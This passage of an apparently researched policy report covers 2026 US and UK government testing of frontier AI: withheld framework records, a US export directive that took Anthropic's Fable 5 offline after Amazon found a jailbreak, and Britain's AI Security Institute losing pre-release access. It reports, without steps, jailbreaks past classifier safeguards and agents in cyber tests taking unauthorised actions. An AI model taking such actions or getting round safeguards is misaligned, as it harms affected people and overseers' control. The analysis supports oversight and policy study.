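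On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found in those categories, despite an agreement struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An agency that withholds records in such a case usually has to list them with its reasons, in what lawyers call a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index that Protect Democracy posted:

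| Withheld records | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. The government claimed in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which is close to the official test for TOP SECRET material. This seems to contradict what the official told Axios in August. But both accounts could be right, because US rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it if a senior official approves each document. Courts usually defer to agencies on this exemption, so it may be the hardest one for Protect Democracy to overcome.

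Exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps confidential. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies give the government about cyber threats and defences. A court might not accept that a government-written policy document fits that description.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including communications with the president and with government lawyers. It fits the draft order, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the finished framework less well, because the usual protection for deliberations covers advice and drafts but not the policy an agency adopts. However, the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents.

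Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information. The government said it had derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Customer lists are a common kind of trade secret, and neither AISI nor CAISI is known to collect them. A rival could use one to see which banks or power companies had chosen another developer's most advanced model.

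The index also shows that the messages to companies began on 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. That fits reports that OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### Whether secrecy reduces leakage

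Classifying test results prevents almost all disclosure through publication. If the NSA had run AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, OpenAI might not have learned that Anthropic had a stronger checkpoint, and foreign intelligence services would not have had an independent estimate of the model's hacking skills. Classified testing could also keep the government's test questions out of developers' training data.

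Secrecy does little to limit what testers can infer. An NSA analyst, probably with more computing power, can estimate a model's size using the same methods as a university researcher, and nobody outside the agency would see the results.

The people involved would at least face stricter vetting, because the most sensitive American work requires the most thorough background checks. But a clearance can't prevent every leak. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. Four years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency, and within weeks the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world. A collection of transcripts showing how to get a frontier model to attack computers would tempt similar thieves. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order could concentrate sensitive details about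 models in federal systems that hostile actors might target.

Although classification keeps the results from the public, the new review lets more officials see them. CAISI's tests already involved experts from other agencies, but the review involves officials from several offices by design. Each may have a legitimate reason to read the results and may also have other uses for them.

### Agencies that test models and may want to use them

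The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Its director has traditionally also led Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Evaluating a model's cyber skills helps with both defense and offense, because the tester has to learn how to get the model to carry out a successful attack.

Suppose an NSA team finds that an unreleased model completes twice as many intrusions with a particular scaffold. Defenders would use that result to estimate what criminals could do once the model is public, but a team that attacks foreign networks could copy the scaffold. The developer would lose nothing to a competitor in either case, but in the second its model would have contributed to operations it never agreed to support. For a company like Anthropic, which refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, that might matter more than losing a trade secret.

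The model may also find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. American agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to report such a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence work. GOLD EAGLE gives them another way to get flaws fixed. But under the order the government may have up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it, so an agency could know about a flaw before the companies that most need to patch it.

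An agency that finds a jailbreak faces a similar choice. CAISI passed the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI to fix. An intelligence agency could instead keep an attack that works on a popular American model and use it against a foreign organisation whose AI agents run on that model. It isn't clear whether the process for software flaws would cover such a case.

The order refers to assessing "advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't mention offensive operations, so how far it is meant to support offensive use is open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service interprets the review as a chance for agencies to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. The Service also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore be testing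 products that its own staff will soon want to use.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a developer's test results in an espionage or hacking operation. Such an operation would be secret, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. The order's reference to limits on "use" suggests that its drafters saw this risk, and a developer could insist on strict terms before handing over a model. Without the text of the framework, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done so.

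This suspicion could do harm even if it is wrong. Foreign governments and banks already worry about depending on American AI, and some may assume that the NSA knows the weaknesses of any model it has tested. That assumption would hurt the American developers that cooperate most closely, and companies outside the framework, including Chinese ones, could use it in their sales pitches.

### What outsiders can no longer check

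Every government tester keeps some things secret for good reason. CAISI doesn't publish its PortBench questions, and AISI doesn't publish transcripts. But because CAISI published its method and scores, critics could see that its estimate of DeepSeek's lag depended heavily on a few private benchmarks, and that its 2025 comparison left out Grok. A classified assessment with the same weaknesses could determine how long a company has to wait before release, and outside critics couldn't point them out.

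The secret threshold makes favouritism hard to detect. If two companies' models scored 58 and 62 on the NSA's benchmark and the threshold were 60, the second company would face a review while the first could release its model immediately. If officials then moved the threshold to 64, neither company would face a review. Only someone who knew both the scores and the dates of any change could tell whether the officials had a technical reason for moving it or wanted to favour the second company. The bodies the NSA director may consult about the threshold include the Pentagon, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

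If the threshold were published, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities most worry American officials. Those are fair reasons to classify the number, but they don't obviously apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or to the terms protecting companies' secrets. The White House has defended the secrecy on national security grounds, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The index that the government sent Protect Democracy in October gives a separate reason for hiding the partners' names, which is that they come from companies' confidential customer lists.

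Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter, more enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give the job to a civilian-led body that the public could see and question.

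Classification also makes independent testers' work harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two outside evaluation groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy pointed out that the two groups can't know whether the government's review tests for the same failure, or whether their recommended fixes conflict with secret federal requirements. They might duplicate the government's work, or assume the NSA had covered a danger that it had missed.

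CAISI could fill part of that gap if it were free to publish, but it is in a weak position to insist on that freedom. Its budget is far smaller than AISI's, and AP reported in November that CAISI had lost staff and still had no permanent director. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run institutions this powerful.

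Some oversight is still possible when testing is classified. The congressional intelligence committees can review secret programmes, and inspectors general can investigate agencies from within. They could ask whether the NSA had treated two companies alike, or whether anyone had used a developer's results in an operation. But when Protect Democracy sued in September, it alleged that Congress hadn't seen even the unclassified rules.

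## The June 2026 export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on classified testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration did not wait for the review process Trump had ordered. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

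Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The directive followed a finding by Amazon researchers about Fable's safeguards. Nothing public shows that the finding came from a government evaluation.

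### From Amazon's researchers to the Commerce Department

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, much of it from unnamed sources. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, were stress-testing Fable 5 when they found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about every developer's frontier models.

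Amazon may not have been the only source. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the five had also found a workaround. That would strengthen the government's case, since several independent discoveries would suggest that the weakness was easy to find. But neither outlet named the companies, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

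Before Fable's release, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agentic work within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed these findings in Fable's model card, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and had not objected.

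A company's finding led to an order within about a day, while a government institute's finding led to no visible action. Anthropic may have closed AISI's route before launch, which would partly explain the difference. It is also possible that nobody senior in Washington had read the model card.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

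### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic objected mainly that the finding was minor. In its statement that evening, it said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed involved a few simple, previously known software flaws. It argued that if the whole industry had to recall products over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

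Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Amazon's report, Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

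An interested party ran these tests, but two outsiders broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved, thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

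The comparison with other models doesn't settle whether Fable's safeguards had failed. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It says the jailbreak got into this safety margin but not past it. An official who knew only that someone had beaten the filter couldn't be sure the next attempt would stop there. But Fox Business reported that officials believed the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Amazon declined to discuss the details, so most outsiders have had to choose between these accounts.

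By the administration's account, it was reacting to how Anthropic handled the finding as well as to the finding itself. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or pause would have prevented them. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to Tom's Hardware. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused.

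### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

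After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Commerce had cited. One concerns exports that serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick didn't explain in the letter how Fable served that purpose, and the restrictions applied to Canadians as much as Russians. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had no ready-made category for AI models because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

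The order applied to people inside the United States because of the concept of a "deemed export". When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic let a French engineer in San Francisco use Fable, it would in effect be exporting the model to France. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, except those with permanent residence.

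Lawyers disagreed about whether letting someone use a model "releases" it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the architecture. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. But the Harvard essay points out that the regulations exclude a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Distillation also takes a great many exchanges, so the argument is stronger against a network of fraudulent accounts than against one foreign employee.

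Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) judged the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". House members said in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) that the action raised important questions for the wider American AI industry. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the legal question.

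IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the order most likely focused on foreigners because export law was the only legal tool immediately available. That law let the government act within hours, but only against foreign users. Americans lost access to the model too, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), all of them American organisations. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. It had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

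In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's testing is the only American government evaluation that clearly played a role in the affair after the launch, and it seems to have helped Anthropic. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had acted against. The public has only Anthropic's account of that view, because officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

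Anthropic also promised designated officials expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It agreed to assign engineers to work alongside government evaluators, report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication and provide computing power for government tests. Some of this continued earlier work, but the government ended the dispute with a claim to more information than it had before.

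According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Another developer would learn little from that word about what a model must do to stay on sale.

### Whether the Pentagon dispute played a part

The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When negotiations failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that label. Some observers suspected that the export order was a continuation of this dispute, which Sacks denied.

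The suspicion has some support, because Commerce restricted only Anthropic, although Amazon's chief executive had warned about every developer. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. But within weeks the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic. Anthropic also had closer relations with the security agencies than the Pentagon dispute suggests, since its engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

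A disagreement about who could use Mythos may have mattered more. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post, officials had approved 111 organisations to receive the model, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

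The Post's story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, but the paper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, as Gizmodo pointed out. Another report claimed that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this report has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

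If the Post is right, some officials already wanted the controls, and Amazon's finding gave them an opportunity to act. That would explain the speed of the order better than the jailbreak alone.

### The incentive to keep bad results from testers

AISI and CAISI depend on developers to volunteer their models, and the June order gave developers a reason to volunteer less. A company that hands over an unfavourable result now has to consider whether another part of the government might use it to stop sales. Without refusing a test, it could quietly give testers less time and access or write a shorter model card. Scenarica's newsletter *The Kill Switch* rated a cut in voluntary safety disclosures, made to avoid attracting regulators, as its most probable scenario, at 35%. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

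A developer that stays quiet about a flaw in its safeguards risks someone else finding it. Suppose the developer estimates a 30% chance that an outsider will find the flaw and tell the government, and a 5% chance that reporting the flaw itself would lead to a suspension. Staying quiet is then safer unless officials respond to more than one in six outside reports with a suspension. Governments can therefore encourage disclosure by treating companies that come forward more gently than companies that others report.

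The events of June are mixed evidence on whether openness helps developers. Anthropic disclosed AISI's jailbreak itself and suffered no visible penalty, whereas Amazon's report led to the model being taken offline, which suggests that openness helps. But Anthropic had also given the government a chance to test Fable and warned it of the release date, and Anthropic still got only 90 minutes' notice.

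The order may also change how developers deal with outside testers. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension, but the next company to call the Treasury might be a competitor that stands to gain. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for every vulnerability, whoever reports it. A cautious developer could choose testing partners without contacts in the White House, or write contracts that restrict whom testers may tell about their findings.

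Independent researchers have reasons for caution too. Axios reported that the administration was using the label "radical Democrat" for a security researcher who had assessed Amazon's report for Anthropic. It also reported that the dispute had raised the question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Export law has discouraged this kind of work before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they covered vulnerability reporting. Luta Security says it took years of renegotiation to win exemptions for defenders.

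So far there is no public evidence that a developer has withheld results because of the order. Anthropic promised to share more, but it did so while it needed the government's permission to sell its product.

### The case for acting on what tests find

Governments test models so that they can act on the dangers they find. A government that promised never to act on test results would get franker answers from developers, but it couldn't use them to protect anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the model might pose a risk that would lead governments to intervene if it came from any other technology. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical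 facts.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad a finding has to be, and who decides. Anthropic and CNAS each proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, and the two overlap considerably:

| What the grade measures | Anthropic's term | CNAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
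| How much human effort an attack still takes | Ease of weaponisation | (none) |
| Whether it works in long, agentic tasks | (none) | Depth |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low for capability gain, because weaker models gave the same results. It might have scored higher for discoverability if five other companies really had found something similar.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to withdrawing the model. In June the government went almost straight to withdrawal. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could have checked Anthropic's claim about Haiku 4.5 quickly, perhaps before Lutnick sent his letter. Government testing might have prevented the order, but it would have required developers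 to share the kind of information that the order discourages them from sharing.

A published scale would make most findings less risky to disclose, because a company could predict the consequences. It wouldn't help with the most serious findings, since a developer that expects a severe grade has the strongest reason to hide the result. Only a legal duty to disclose would address that, but such a duty also makes developers reluctant to share information. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU AI Office has published legal powers to demand access, yet developers hesitate to share with it because it is a regulator.

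### Reactions in the industry and abroad

Security professionals mostly opposed the order. AI Village, a group that organises public attacks on AI systems at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft an open letter on 14 June asking for a more transparent process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepted that states may regulate their companies but said this approach did far more harm than good to cybersecurity. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". An official seemed to confirm this, saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

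Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the unpredictability of American policy more than the idea of control. It warned that abrupt reversals confuse markets and undermine cooperation with allies. RUSI worried that decisions on access had moved to a few national security officials. It argued that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain with Washington alone, and a company just labelled a supply chain risk has little power to refuse.

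Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive took it away within days. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. Discussions at the summit also covered a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models, but according to RUSI, European leaders did not discuss the directive itself. RUSI expected the cut-off to strengthen calls for home-grown AI, and noted that a British group including BAE Systems had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

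The order also applied to foreign government testers. Chatham House said such restrictions cut off other countries' AI safety institutes, and argued that this weakens the evidence available to everyone. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let AISI's British staff keep testing the safeguards they had helped examine before launch.

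## Anthropic's refusal to give Britain Mythos 5.1, and the fear of helping domestic champions

Commerce withdrew that letter at the end of June, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to let British officials test its models. On 1 September 2026 it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both built on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos, which allows sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable blocks, went only to vetted American organisations. AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before the launch.

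British officials worried that American developers were going along with the Trump administration's protectionism. The case is also relevant to another fear, that government testers might pass what they learn to a domestic champion, a national company that their government supports as industrial policy. Nobody has shown that this fear influenced Anthropic, but Britain and the EU are both paying to build their own AI industries while asking to look inside American AI companies.

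### What is confirmed and what is only reported

The Financial Times first reported the story, citing unnamed sources. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the newspaper's main claims that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. He told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing the older Mythos 5 in the week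 of the Financial Times story, after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that it didn't have Mythos 5.1 either.

Anthropic stated the restriction in its launch announcement but did not explain it. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. It declined to comment to the Financial Times and did not respond to IT Pro for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Neither side has said whether AISI asked for the model and Anthropic refused, or Anthropic never offered it.

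| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, on the record |
| Only American organisations had the model at launch | Anthropic's announcement and AISI's director |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office, AISI's director and AISI's published results |
| The White House asked developers to hold models back from AISI | Politico's unnamed sources, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
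| The request caused Anthropic's decision | Press accounts, but nobody at Anthropic |
| Washington later dropped the request | The Telegraph |

### Possible reasons for the decision

Some Whitehall officials suspected from the start that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times article. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's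 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A standing policy of this kind would explain both companies' behaviour. OpenAI could have shared GPT-6 Astra with AISI because the US had already reviewed it, while the review of Mythos 5.1 was unfinished. But the dates are unclear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. The restriction was already in place on 1 September, so an order given after that day couldn't have caused it.

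Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, raised another difficulty, which is that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review. One thing that changed between the two models was AISI's own accident in July, when agents in its cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

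Anthropic may therefore have hesitated to send its newest model to an institute whose last test had reached real people. That is a guess, and OpenAI evidently didn't hesitate. On 23 October AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, and Anthropic analysed the accident separately.

None of these accounts includes a worry that AISI would help British companies. The closest is a worry about control rather than leaks, from Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

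### What has happened since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

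Later events support this for two of the three companies. Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in December AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. No public report says that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

The gap mattered because a tester can still get safeguards changed before a launch. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in July, so it was well placed to check the claimed improvement before partners relied on it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so the public was unlikely to see an independent American check.

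In London the concern was dependence. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. According to Minval Politika, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

### How a tester could help a national company

A tester could help a domestic champion through people, through ministers or through advice.

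People carry knowledge between jobs, and AISI recruits partly from technology companies. The best-documented recent move went from the British state to an American developer. Matt Clifford had planned to remain chair of the research agency ARIA while working for Anthropic, but he resigned as chair within days. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a letter from the MPs who oversee the business department, asked what conflict-of-interest assessment the department had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies.

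Ministers can combine the two roles more directly. Until July 2026, AISI was part of DSIT, the department that had created the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished DSIT. AI policy and engagement with AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), and most of the rest of DSIT went to the business department.

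The change put some distance between testing and industrial policy, but not at ministerial level. When the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan in September, it addressed him as a minister in both departments. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he lobbied Washington to let AISI see American models and, the same weekend, prepared a speech arguing that Britain must develop more technology itself. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes an October package that gave AISI another £120 million, gave the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million, and put £60 million into a procurement scheme that buys AI security and assurance, among other things.

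The package doesn't require AISI to share results with the fund. But AISI's job includes briefing ministers, and a minister who learned that a British model solved 12 of 50 tasks while an American one solved 40 would naturally ask how to close the gap.

An evaluator who was trying to do a good job could also pass on one developer's know-how by advising another, much as a notes file could pass through CAISI from one developer to another. At AISI, the know-how would mostly concern safeguards. Suppose an evaluator breaks the safeguards of a British developer's first large model and suggests that the filter should read the whole conversation, because attackers can split a harmful request across several messages that each look harmless. If the evaluator learned this from a confidential document on how an American company built its classifiers, the British company has received part of the American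 company's design work for free.

AISI has much less to pass on about building a capable model. A national developer could train on the institute's stored transcripts, but only if someone deliberately handed over the files, which would be an ordinary breach of confidence.

### The plans that make the fear plausible

Britain has a potential domestic champion in Cosine, a start-up barely three years old. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was developing Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda to help shape the model. Cosine is training it on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. AISI has advertised priority access to the same national computing programme, but using the same computer wouldn't necessarily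 give Cosine access to AISI's files.

techUK's promotional article *Sovereign AI for Central Government* describes Cosine's model as government-backed and suggests that departments could use it. If they did, AISI would be an obvious body to test it.

The Sovereign AI Fund started in April 2026 with £500 million, according to Raconteur. Its investments show how hard it is to say which companies are domestic. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* names Ineffable Intelligence, a model developer founded by a former DeepMind researcher, and Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind is itself headquartered in London. If OpenAI worried about a British favourite, a Google company might be a more serious concern than Cosine.

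American restrictions have strengthened the case for these plans. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords debate held soon after the June directive, in which a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute predicted that access would be cut off again and argued for a British sovereign model. The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* reports that in the summer Narayan cited the controls on Mythos to support £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including £150 million to buy chips from British companies. Each time Washington withholds a model, Britain has more reason to build its own, which also gives American developers more reason to question whose interests AISI serves.

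The EU faces the same tension on a larger scale. French and German officials want Europe to depend as little as possible on Silicon Valley. The Commission's technological sovereignty package includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand European computing capacity, and a revision of the law that supports chipmaking. The most obvious beneficiary among model developers is Mistral AI, a French company whose shareholders include the state investment bank and which President Macron has publicly promoted.

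The Commission also set up the EU AI Office to do both jobs. Some of its units enforce the AI Act and study safety, while others promote AI innovation and support European research. An official who reads an American developer's technical file may work in the same building as one who decides how to help Mistral.

### The Chinese approval panels

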